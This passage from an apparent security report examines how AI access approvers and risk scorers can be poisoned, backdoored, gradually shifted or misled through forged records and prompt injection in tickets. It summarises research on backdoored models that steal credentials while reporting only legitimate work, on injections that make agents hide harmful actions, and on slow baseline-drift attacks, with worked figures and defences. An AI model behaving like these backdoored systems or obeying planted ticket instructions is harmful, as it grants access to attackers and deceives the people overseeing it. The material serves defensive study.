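| Data engineer | The whole training table | Add all 60 at once |
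| Service account that copies logs | Records on their way to the table | Insert records if an attacker takes over the account |
| Human resources clerk | Departments, job titles and start dates | Change the facts attached to genuine grants |
| Requester | Their own requests | Deceive an approver or work with one |

Nobi and colleagues propose training models directly on raw facts from systems such as email and human resources, so that administrators don't have to design special attributes for access control. This saves work, but it also means that people who maintain ordinary staff records supply evidence for access decisions, a role that is easy to overlook.

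A requester might be able to poison the model without getting any undeserved approvals. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves every outcome correct and adds a trigger only to examples that already have the desired outcome. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) applies this approach to software that detects malicious files. An employee could try something similar by submitting only legitimate requests, all for the same unusual number of minutes as the trigger.

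Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested a clean-label attack on a model that learned to drive in a simulated racing game by copying an expert. The model is similar in principle to an access classifier that copies human approvers. They put a small red square on 5 per cent of the frames in which the expert accelerated, or 2.31 per cent of all the training data, without changing the expert's actions. The poisoned model chose to accelerate in 96 per cent of test frames that contained the square, compared with 31 per cent for a model trained without it. Its average driving score was almost the same, at 839 against 841.

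The same share of 12,000 access records would be about 277 requests. But the attack wouldn't work on the counting model above. If the legitimate requests came from the IT department, the training data would still contain three 47-minute requests from facilities, all refused. A model that adds up evidence from each fact separately might give the unusual duration too much weight in favour of approval, so a company would have to test its own model to find out.

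### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Language models that approve access requests learn mostly from text that developers gather from the web for pretraining, the first stage of training. Researchers used to measure attacks on pretraining by the share of the text an attacker controlled, which suggested that larger training sets would be safer.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged this view. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, so larger models received more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained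 a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

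The result doesn't show that 250 documents could make an AI approver release passwords. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, but an attacker would need the approver to produce a believable approval for a chosen request. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a working assistant.

The researchers ran a separate experiment on fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

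*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) studies an even simpler behaviour, in which a model learns to agree when it sees a trigger. The rate of "Sure" answers approached 100 per cent with 20 to 50 poisoned examples in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000. This behaviour is closer to an approver's job, because "approve" is also a short, fixed answer.

### More harmful behaviours

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to steal login credentials. The models worked normally as software assistants until the system date reached 2026. After that, they uploaded the user's credentials while carrying out legitimate tasks, and their replies mentioned only the legitimate work. They stole credentials on at least 99.6 per cent of requests made after the trigger date.

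This behaviour took many more examples to teach. In 161 training runs with different amounts of data, no run produced a backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. Chance also affected results near that boundary, where four runs with the same amounts of data had success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

Clean examples helped to keep the attack hidden. When they at least equalled the poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. The other 20 often caused attempts to steal credentials on ordinary requests.

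Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later clean training, a question Souly and colleagues had left open. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used to pretrain three models, then trained each on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

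In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor worked on 92.7 per cent of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and on 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of symbols. Hu and colleagues tried each prompt 32 times and counted the backdoor as working if any attempt produced the command. An approver that evaluates each request once would give an attacker fewer chances.

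The attack also needed far more material than the gibberish backdoor. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, a 200th of the original number, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single run. The amount of material needed to poison a language model therefore depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the stage of training. In these experiments, it ranged from a few dozen examples to hundreds of thousands of documents.

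### Ratings as a way in

Some developers also retrain their models on users' ratings of answers. Delinea used ratings to improve its AI approver during the private preview and promised not to train on customer data without permission. When a user flagged a decision, the company's engineers would see the request, its risk data and the user's comments to troubleshoot it.

Delinea could have kept its promise if the engineers used the ratings to fix faults or adjust the model's instructions. In that case, a dishonest rating could affect later decisions only by misleading an engineer. Delinea no longer mentions the rating feature on its current product page, but it still asks there for customer feedback "to optimize results over time".

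Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what could happen if a developer did retrain on ratings. Their attacker was an ordinary user who could write prompts and rate answers but couldn't write the answers. So the attacker asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gave a positive rating whenever it chose the false one.

The researchers simulated this with a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 rated answers, of which 10 per cent were malicious. After the attack, the model chose false claims about invented things in up to 65 per cent of two-choice questions, up from 5 per cent. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones were enough to raise the rate at which the model chose the false answer from 34 to 73 per cent.

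The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were malicious, the false claims appeared in only 16 per cent of its answers. The attack worked better for insecure programming habits, which appeared in 60 per cent of the model's solutions. With another common training method, the false claims appeared in only about 11 per cent of two-choice answers and 5 per cent of written ones. An approver's decision resembles the two-choice test, where the attack did best, but the attack's success also depends heavily on the training method.

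*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on human feedback was relatively robust, because an attacker had to poison at least 5 per cent of the data, which may be impractical. For a public chatbot, that could mean a huge number of ratings. But if the vendor trained a separate model for each customer, one dishonest administrator could easily supply enough. If a company's approvers rated all 600 decisions a month, 5 per cent would be 30 ratings, and if they rated only one in ten, it would be three.

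### Replaced and tampered model files

An attacker who can replace the model file doesn't need to forge records or ratings. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes how IBM's X-Force Red, which carries out authorised attacks on clients' systems, has reached the places where companies train and store their models.

In one scenario, an attacker gets into a company through a phishing message, gains higher rights in its Active Directory, and takes over a data scientist's workstation. The attacker uses credentials on that machine to enter the company's cloud training service, where a notebook contains the unprotected password for the model registry, the catalogue of models ready for use.

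In another, the attacker has stolen credentials for Amazon's SageMaker, a service for training and running models. With these credentials, the attacker can only read information in SageMaker but can write to the storage where it keeps its files. The attacker downloads a model, alters it and uploads it again. A company that checks only who can change models in SageMaker would miss an account that can replace them in storage.

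The altered file attacks the server without changing the model's decisions, although Hawkins calls this model poisoning. The file uses pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. When the server opens the file, the instructions run and give the attacker control of the server.

Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes a similar attack on Google's Vertex AI. The company's researchers deployed a malicious model in their own test project and used it to copy the other models there, including fine-tuned ones. They also found that someone with permission to run custom training jobs could reach much more stored data than that permission should have allowed. Google has fixed both flaws.

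Malicious code and altered model parameters need different defences. A file format that holds only numbers can prevent malicious code from running, but it cannot prevent a backdoor that consists entirely of altered parameters, which are also numbers. Malicious code might let an attacker read every access request or send false approvals from the server. A model with altered parameters would issue bad grants through the normal approval process, without any malicious code.

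The write access in Hawkins's scenario would be enough to upload such a model. Results from Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that it could appear to work normally. Their smaller backdoored model chose the right action on 88.0 per cent of ordinary requests, against 87.7 per cent for a clean model trained in the same way. In the attack they studied, a publisher releases a backdoored model for download, so a company could also install one without any break-in. None of these demonstrations changed the decisions of an access-decision model, but together they cover most of the steps needed to do so.

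Hawkins advises companies to keep the credentials of people who manage model training in a PAM system. This is sensible, but if an AI model approves requests for those credentials, a poisoned model could release the password an attacker needs to tamper with its replacement.

### Whether hosted models avoid the problem

A company's employees generally can't poison the parameters of a hosted model in a product like Iris Approver, because they can't reach them. This depends on Delinea keeping its promises about stateless processing and training. If it does, forged records like the 60 in the example would not corrupt the model.

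But hosting doesn't protect a model if an attacker can influence its training data. Souly and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They supplied the training examples without handling the model's parameters, and the number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack succeeded. A company that fine-tuned a hosted model on its own past approvals would face much the same risk as one that trained its own classifier.

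An outsider could also poison the web text used to train a hosted model before any customer uses it. Work by Hu and colleagues makes this more plausible, because their backdoor survived clean training and responded to file paths containing one company's name, including paths absent from the poisoned text. The success rate for this trigger rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest.

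Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger than 4 billion parameters, to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this. They taught the model to produce one fixed command and left open whether more flexible behaviour would last as well. Poisoning a hosted approver this way would be a slow and uncertain route into any one company, but if it worked, every customer using that model would have the same backdoor.

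## Slowly shifting a model's picture of normal behaviour

A behavioural risk scorer is easier to poison than a hosted language model because it learns from the everyday activity of the accounts it monitors. Anyone who can use one of those accounts can add to the training data just by using it, without access to a training table or model file. Each action can be one the account is permitted to take.

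### How a scorer builds a baseline

*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes a typical design. Over a recent window, 14 days by default, the system counts the applications each user logged into, the internet addresses and devices those logins came from, and the types of request. It also records the share of login attempts that succeeded. Groups such as marketing, finance and research have their own baselines, because people in different jobs use systems differently.

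The scorer can compare an account with its own past and with its peers. An administrator who opens 40 secrets in a day may be far above their own average but close to their colleagues' if the whole team is moving to a new server.

The detector in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) keeps separate baselines for 16 categories of behaviour. Some of its alerts depend on novelty, such as a person's first use of a dataset, and others on how many standard deviations a volume lies from its average. If a detector keeps learning, novelty alerts are easier to suppress than volume alerts, because a dataset is no longer new after its first use.

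The baseline affects access through the score, which can determine whether a security reviewer sees a request. Suppose the invented company rates an account as high risk when it has opened more than 10 secrets above its baseline that day. If an account with a baseline of 5 has opened 30 secrets, its next request goes to the reviewer, unless somebody has raised the baseline to 55. The human or model that makes the final decision may be working correctly but relying on a bad score.

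### Why the baseline has to keep changing

A fixed baseline goes out of date. *METANOIA* (2025), a paper on intrusion detectors that track programs, files and network connections, gives the example of the Firefox browser. During training, Firefox contacts one internet address and reads two system files. Later it contacts another address and reads two different files. This is equally harmless, but the detector raises an alert as it would for an attack. Security staff who receive enough of these false alerts will start to ignore them.

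Vendors therefore let the baseline change. Microsoft's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* describes models that "continuously learn and adapt over time", and recommends using such tools alongside PAM. But relearning gives an attacker repeated chances to influence the model. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in an earlier paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that an attacker can make a weak attack much stronger by spreading it over many rounds of retraining.

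### From 5 secrets a day to 65

The simplest updating rule is a weighted average:

new baseline = (1 − λ) × old baseline + λ × today's activity

Here λ is the weight given to today's activity. The system raises an alert when that activity exceeds the baseline by more than τ, and in this example it doesn't learn from days with an alert.

Suppose an account normally opens 5 secrets a day, with τ = 10 and λ = 0.05. The attacker can open 15 on the first day without an alert, and the baseline becomes 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 15 = 5.5. The next day's limit is 15.5. An attacker who stays exactly at the limit adds λ × τ = 0.5 to the baseline every day. (Nobody can open half a secret, but rounding makes little difference over time.)

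| Days spent at the limit | Baseline | Secrets a day without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 15 | 25 |
| 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 100 | 55 | 65 |

On the first day, 65 secrets would have exceeded the limit by 50. After 100 days, the same number is within the limit, and the system has raised no alerts.

The system needs to ignore days that raise an alert. If it learned from those days too, a single day with 1,005 secrets would raise the baseline straight to 55 and trigger only one alert.

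A smaller λ slows the attacker. At λ = 0.01, the same shift takes 500 days. But the baseline also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes in behaviour. When a person's workload changes permanently, the baseline takes about 14 days to cover half the difference with λ = 0.05, and about 69 days with λ = 0.01.

### Capping the drift

A better protection is to limit how far the baseline can move from a reference value that somebody has checked. If the company caps total drift at 10, the baseline can't rise above 15, so the account can open at most 15 + 10 = 25 secrets without an alert. The attacker reaches that limit in 20 days and can't go beyond it.

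The cap works only if the reference stays fixed. Suppose the system replaces the reference with the current baseline every 30 days to save staff work. Each period then lets the attacker open another 10 secrets a day, and by day 90 the account can open 45 a day.

A fixed reference makes more work for honest users. Someone who moves to a job that needs 40 secrets a day will set off an alert every day until a person approves a new reference. The approval step also needs protection, because an attacker who can persuade a busy manager to approve a new reference doesn't need to wait 100 days.

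### The first studies, on network traffic

Researchers worked out most of this on network detectors over 15 years ago. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector for Abilene, a US backbone network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic. It raised an alert when too much traffic remained after subtracting those patterns.

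The attacker wanted to flood a target with traffic without setting off the detector. In the week before the flood, they sent junk traffic along the same route, adding more when the route was already busy. This made the route look naturally erratic, so the later flood seemed less unusual. When the junk increased average traffic on the affected links by 10 per cent, the share of floods that the detector missed rose from 3.67 to 28 per cent.

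Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a slower version called Boiling Frog. The detector retrained every week and threw out any data it had flagged. The attacker increased the affected links' average traffic by a fixed percentage each week. At 5 per cent a week, the detector missed 50 per cent of floods after three weeks, and at 15 per cent it missed more than 70 per cent. On the slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5 per cent of the junk traffic.

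These multi-week figures come from simulated traffic. The real Abilene data changed so much that the detector didn't work reliably from one week to the next, even without an attacker. The researchers argue that the steady simulated traffic was an easy case, where the detector should have succeeded.

An access scorer that measures activity in standard deviations has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, the contractor averaged three vault requests a week with a standard deviation of one. If the company investigates any week more than three standard deviations above the average, the limit is six requests. A contractor who alternates between one request a week and five keeps the average at three but eventually doubles the standard deviation, which raises the limit to nine.

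The proposed defence, also called ANTIDOTE, measures spread with medians, which a few extreme values hardly change. Nelson (2010) reports in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that ANTIDOTE and the PCA detector performed similarly on clean data, but that with 10 per cent junk traffic the PCA detector became significantly worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse.

Medians help less when the attacker supplies most of the data. If the baseline is the median of the last 21 days, an attacker who stays at the limit for 11 days raises it by the full 10 and can then start again from the new level. After 55 days, 65 secrets a day pass as normal, which is sooner than under the averaging rule.

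### How much of the data the attacker controls

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses how far an attacker can shift a simple anomaly detector. The detector averages its past data to find a centre and flags anything more than a fixed distance from it. The attacker can add data but can't change existing data. The attacker's best strategy is to place each new point exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the behaviour they want accepted.

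The speed of this attack depends on whether the detector discards old points. If it keeps a fixed number of points, n, then i attack points move the centre by i/n, measured in multiples of r. If it never discards points, the shift is at most ln(1 + i/n), because each new point moves the centre less than the one before.

The secrets example corresponds to n = 20 and r = 10. Raising the baseline by 50 is a shift of five times r, which takes 5 × 20 = 100 days if the detector discards old data. If it keeps all its data, the same shift takes at least 20 × (e⁵ − 1), or about 2,948 days (eight years), but the detector would also take years to adjust to a legitimate change of job.

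Kloft and Laskov then considered an attacker who supplies only a fraction ν of the data, while legitimate activity keeps pulling the centre back. The average shift cannot exceed ν/(1 − ν) times r, however long the attack lasts. For the secrets example, this gives the following limits.

| Share of days the attacker controls | Highest average baseline | Secrets a day without an alert |
|---|---|---|
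| 20% | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 15 | 25 |
| 80% | 45 | 55 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

They checked the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. They calculated that the attacker would need to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2 per cent, simulated poisoning failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16 per cent.

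That is much less reassuring for a personal baseline than for a busy website, where 15 per cent of the traffic is a lot to generate. A dishonest employee produces all the activity on their own account, so the last row of the table applies. It also applies to an intruder who uses a stolen account every day and adds enough activity to the owner's to reach the limit, because the scorer uses only the daily total.

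As another safeguard, Kloft and Laskov suggest that the system stop learning if false alarms increase, because honest activity starts to fall outside the boundary as the centre moves towards the attacker. But false alarms would never increase in the secrets example. The system there raises an alert only for too much activity, so the owner's usual 5 secrets still pass when the baseline is 55.

### Faces that change a little at a time

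Some face recognition systems also keep learning. Each time they accept a face, they may add the new image to the user's template, the stored record they compare faces with, to keep up with ageing, glasses or a beard.

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes how this kind of gradual shift can give an attacker permanent access to a face recognition system. The attacker could stand in front of the camera and had one photograph of the victim, but had no direct access to the stored template. The attacker presented a series of altered appearances, each close enough for the system to accept and a little nearer to the attacker's own face. Eventually the system accepted both the attacker and the victim, so the victim had no reason to enrol again.

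The attack worked in over 70 per cent of cases with fewer than ten attempts when the attacker knew which recognition network the system used, but in about 15 per cent when the attacker had to practise on a different network. Keeping the model secret helped considerably, although most attackers can guess that an access scorer counts requests.

The first of the study's two lessons for access systems is that a separate, stricter threshold for learning would slow the attack. Lovisotto and colleagues note that systems generally use the same threshold to accept a face and to learn from it. If the secrets system still raised alerts at 10 above the baseline but learned only from days within 3 of it, the attacker would gain 0.15 a day and need about 333 days instead of 100.

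The second defence is to check the direction of change. Genuine changes to a face vary in direction, while an attacker's changes all move the same way. A check for this caught over 99 per cent of attacks after two altered images, but it also raised false alarms. When it was set to miss attacks and wrongly flag genuine updates at the same rate, that rate was between 7 and 14 per cent.

A count of secrets can only go up or down, so the defender learns less from the direction of a change. But if a legitimately used account is equally likely to be above or below its baseline on any day, the chance of it being above 20 days in a row is about one in a million. A run like that is worth investigating, even though the cause will often be a new project.

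### Whether the old results apply to access systems

Newer detectors still have the features that these attacks exploit. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* uses a 14-day window, so two weeks of altered behaviour replace a user's entire baseline. For an account that makes three vault requests a week, that baseline is six requests. The network detector in the Abilene study took 2,016 measurements a week, so an access baseline may be easier to replace because it contains so few data points.

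Security practitioners have taken the problem seriously for some time. *Breaking NBAD & UEBA Talk* (Herring, 2019) presented ways to poison the data behind commercial-style behaviour analytics, with working code. Exabeam, which sells such analytics, now tells its customers in *Why Low-And-Slow Attacks Look Normal* (Willbanks, 2026) that misuse can grow in small, permitted steps that never cross a threshold. Willbanks recommends a method close to a drift cap, which adds up risk over time so that many small changes eventually count as a large one.

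*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), by contrast, argues that autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and flag data they reproduce poorly, can resist poisoning even while they keep training. The averaging rule is about the easiest detector to shift, so its 100 days are not a forecast for a commercial product. Products also combine several signals, so an attacker who has gradually raised the number of secrets they request may still set off an alert by using a new device or working at an odd hour. However, they need to shift only the signals that their final request would disturb.

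OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* summarises a more recent study of AI agents that try to detect when someone is gradually corrupting what they observe. The agents missed drift below a certain threshold, and every detector missed drift that rose and fell in a regular cycle. Access logs are very different from an agent's observations, but the second finding is a reason not to rely only on a test for steady increases.

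*Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a thesis from Purdue University, estimates how many harmless-looking records an attacker would need to get past three common types of detector. A company could ask its vendor for the same estimate, expressed as days of activity from one ordinary account.

### Comparing an account with its peers

Peer comparison closes much of the gap that personal baselines leave, because employees control their own history but not their colleagues'. Suppose ten backup contractors each open 5 secrets a day, and the system raises an alert when anyone exceeds the group's average by more than 10. One dishonest contractor can open at most 16 a day without an alert, however many months they spend preparing. The limit is 16 rather than 15 because their own activity raises the average slightly.

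This protection weakens as more of the group becomes dishonest or falls under an attacker's control. If five of the ten accounts increase their activity together, each can open 25 secrets a day. With eight, each can open 55, and with all ten there is no limit. A median works better here than it does for a personal baseline. With four bad accounts out of ten, the group's median is still 5 and the limit is still 15. With six, the median rises with the bad accounts' activity and the limit disappears.

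Honest peers can also make misuse harder to detect. During a server migration, the whole team may open 50 secrets a day for legitimate work, so a dishonest member can open just as many without standing out. Peer comparison is also less useful for small groups. A company with three domain administrators can't learn much from their average, and an automated service account may have no real peers at all.

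### The price of patience

Slow attacks also give defenders more time to catch the attacker. The attacker in the secrets example opens 3,975 secrets over the 100 days, compared with 500 for an honest user. Each access leaves a log entry, and a colleague, an auditor or a recorded session might expose the attacker. If each day carried an independent 1 per cent chance of discovery by some means other than the model, the attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of being caught within 100 days.

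The attacker may also gain little by raising the baseline first. Someone who wants 65 particular secrets could open 10 extra a day from the start and have them all within a week. Raising the baseline is worthwhile mainly for someone who needs many secrets at once, for example because the vault changes each password after use and the early ones would stop working.

So the reply is fairly convincing for large thefts, but weaker when a small shift is enough. Over 20 days, the same 1 per cent daily risk adds up to only 18 per cent. An attacker who wants a single domain administrator password may not need even that long. If the scorer would rate the request as risky mainly because the account has no history of such requests, the attacker can first volunteer for a maintenance job that requires the password, request it legitimately and do the work properly, so that the next request is no longer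 the account's first.

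## Manipulating the tickets, records and attributes a model reads

An attacker can also falsify what the model reads about a single request, without changing the model or its baselines. If the records supporting the contractor's request are false, even a properly trained model can release a domain administrator password to the wrong person.

### Who can write each input

A language-model approver that uses every available source might read six kinds of input before it answers the contractor.

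| Input | In the contractor's request | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason and duration | A failed backup, two hours | The requester |
| Ticket | Ticket 4127 | Whoever opened it, and anyone who can edit or comment on it |
| Attributes | Contractor, backup team | Human resources and directory staff |
| Risk score | Low | Nobody directly, but the account's own activity moves it |
| Retrieved policy | The company's rules on backup work | Anyone who can edit the documents the model searches |
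| Memory | Notes from earlier requests | The model, working from text that other people wrote |

Companies usually guard these records less closely than the vault, often for good reasons. A helpdesk, for example, has to accept tickets from people who aren't administrators. Many helpdesks also turn incoming emails into tickets, so in some companies someone outside the company can write to one of the six inputs.

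Delinea's published example checks for Iris Approver vary a lot in how hard they would be to cheat. One approves a request only if the justification contains the phrase "#ScheduledMaintenance". The requester writes the justification, so this tests only whether they know the phrase. Another accepts requests only between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays, and an attacker can wait to submit a request during those hours.

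Other examples use information from elsewhere. One requires the ticket to be in progress and approved, and another requires the system named in the ticket to match the application that the secret belongs to. A third refuses anyone whose account isn't on a list stored with the secret, so an unlisted attacker would need someone who controls the secret to add them.

Delinea advises customers to write specific, objective conditions and to avoid vague ones such as "user is trustworthy". This is good advice, but an objective condition, such as the required phrase, can still depend on what the requester says.

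### Two records from one person

Delinea's rule against requesters who opened their own ticket is more useful, because it tests whether the ticket is independent of the stated reason.

Suppose the company receives 1,000 requests with plausible reasons, of which 10 are dishonest, and 90 per cent of the honest requests have a matching ticket. A ticket check then passes 891 of the 990 honest requests. If someone other than the requester has to open the ticket, perhaps only one of the ten dishonest requesters gets one, so 1 of the 892 requests that pass is dishonest.

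If requesters can open their own tickets, all ten dishonest ones will. The check then turns away only honest people who forgot to open a ticket, so the share of dishonest requests rises slightly, from 1 in 100 before the check to 10 in 901, or about 1 in 90, after it. When a requester writes both the reason and the ticket, the ticket gives the model no independent evidence for the reason.

The contractor could get around the rule by asking a colleague to open the ticket, using a second account, or citing a genuine ticket about somebody else's problem. A rule that checks only who created the ticket would also miss a requester who edited it later.

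Better evidence would come from a system that the requester can't write to. A separate monitoring system that records whether each backup finished would be safer than the backup software's own log, because the contractor maintains that software and may be able to change the log.

Repetition can similarly mislead a model that keeps notes. The model might read the contractor's reason, the contractor's ticket and its own note about last week's ticket, and find that all three agree.

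### An early attack on an access classifier

A classifier uses attributes rather than tickets, and an attacker may be able to change them. *Machine Learning in Access Control* warns of attackers who supply false information about users and resources, and of attribute hiding, in which they remove some attributes. For example, if an attacker deletes the end date from a contractor's record, a model might treat the contractor as a permanent employee.

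Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu (2022) studied the first kind of attack in *Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning Based Access Control*. They used two simulated systems in which a ResNet, a type of deep neural network, decided who may do what. The attacker knew everything about the model, including its parameters (a white-box setting).

The attack looks for changes to a refused request that make this quantity as small as possible:

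g = loss toward "grant" + weighted size of the change

The first part is large when the model is far from granting the request and close to zero when it is nearly certain to grant it. The second part penalises large changes, with weights that make the penalty higher for some attributes than for others.

In an invented example of how the weights work, an employee requests eight hours' access, and the model estimates a 0.20 chance of approval, well below the 0.90 threshold. One common measure of loss is the negative logarithm of that estimate. The employee can ask for a shorter time, which has a weight of 0.2, or get their department changed in the staff records. In the table, changing the department has a weight of 0.2 at first and 1.0 once the company protects that attribute.

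| Change | Estimated chance of approval | Loss | g, department unprotected | g, department protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Shorter duration | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| New department | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.05 |

Without protection, changing the department gives the lowest value of g, and the model grants the request. With protection, shortening the duration gives the lowest value, but this raises the estimate only to 0.60, so the model still refuses.

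The higher cost blocks one way to obtain a grant, but others may remain. If the shorter duration had raised the estimate above 0.90, the attack would have succeeded without changing the department.

Manipulating a model's inputs is evasion because it leaves the model unchanged. A clean copy given the same false attributes would make the same mistake. A false department in an account's staff record may persist for months and help every later request from that account, but correcting the record ends the problem without repairing the model.

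### What the simulation leaves open

The experiment can't show how often the attack would work in a real company, because it represents the difficulty of each change only as a number. An employee without access to the staff records can't change their department unless they deceive or bribe someone who has access, while a human resources clerk might make the change in minutes.

Full knowledge of the model also helps the attacker a great deal, as it did in the face recognition attack by Lovisotto and colleagues. An outsider without it could submit requests and watch the answers, but each refusal would leave a record.

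In the earlier work on deep learning for access control, Nobi and colleagues noted that access data differ from images in ways that could help defenders. For instance, a company could reject impossible combinations, such as a cleaner's job title in the database team. The researchers also suggested adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples with correct labels to the training data. They did not advocate simply replacing traditional access control with a neural network.

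Researchers simulate access systems partly because few real-world datasets are public. A later version of *Machine Learning in Access Control* still lists this scarcity among the field's main limitations.

An attacker can also evade a model without falsifying any attributes. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of evasion research, describes an attack on a model that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who wants to open a particular patient's record. They first choose a series of other records to open, so that the model flags neither those nor the one they want.

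A vault user could try the same thing by opening several related secrets before the one they wanted. But the hospital attack also assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model and at least some of the access logs. Staff would know part of the logs from their own work and from watching colleagues, but they would rarely know the model's parameters.

### Instructions hidden in a ticket

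Language models have a different weakness, which is that they can follow instructions in text they were supposed to treat as evidence. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares prompt injection to the phishing emails and web scams that trick people.

In the running example, the approver fetches ticket 4127 to check it against the contractor's reason. The ticket's text then enters the model's input alongside the company's checks. If someone has added a passage addressed to the model, the model may treat it as part of its instructions and approve a request that fails those checks. Anyone who can comment on the ticket could add such a passage, not just the requester.

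Security writers now routinely treat tickets as a route for this attack. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) covers tickets, documents and query results, and *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) includes tickets in its definition of indirect prompt injection.

Several demonstrations have targeted the kinds of workplace system that an approver might read:

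- PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows an injection that made Atlassian's AI agent leak Jira tickets and internal documents to an attacker.
- Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that hidden text in Microsoft's development platform could make a coding agent reach sensitive data with a developer's permissions.
- In Cloud Security Alliance's *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table*, a security vendor asked an agent to close a ticket, and the agent deleted a table from a live database.

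In these cases the agents misused access that they or their users already had. An approver is a more valuable target in one respect, because it can grant new access. But its job is also narrower, and if it can only return a verdict, it can't delete a table, whatever instructions the ticket contains.

In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers make significant use of prompt injection. By August 2026 criminals were developing tools for it, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

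### How often injections succeed

The security company Gray Swan worked with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes to run a public competition on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer, and some of the simulated websites included approval workflows.

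Each participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a file. To win, they had to make the model carry out a specified harmful action and give a final answer that didn't reveal it. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2 per cent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues describe these results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Someone attacking a company's approver would usually know much less, but could try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 0.5 per cent chance, 100 attempts would give a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. In a PAM system, those attempts would leave odd tickets and refused requests on record, unless the attacker could practise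 elsewhere on the same model.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers who had 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

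But a company can't assume that its approver uses one of these models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of a wide range of models, some of them small or old, found that 19.6 per cent of attacked runs ended in a compromise. Injections also disrupted ordinary work, reducing the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 77.5 per cent to 62.6 per cent. A planted instruction might therefore cause an approver to mishandle a legitimate request even if it fails to gain the attacker access.

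### False claims of approval

An attacker can mislead a model with a ticket that contains no instructions, for example by falsely claiming in it that the head of IT has already approved the work. Any approver has to take statements like this into account, because many of them are true.

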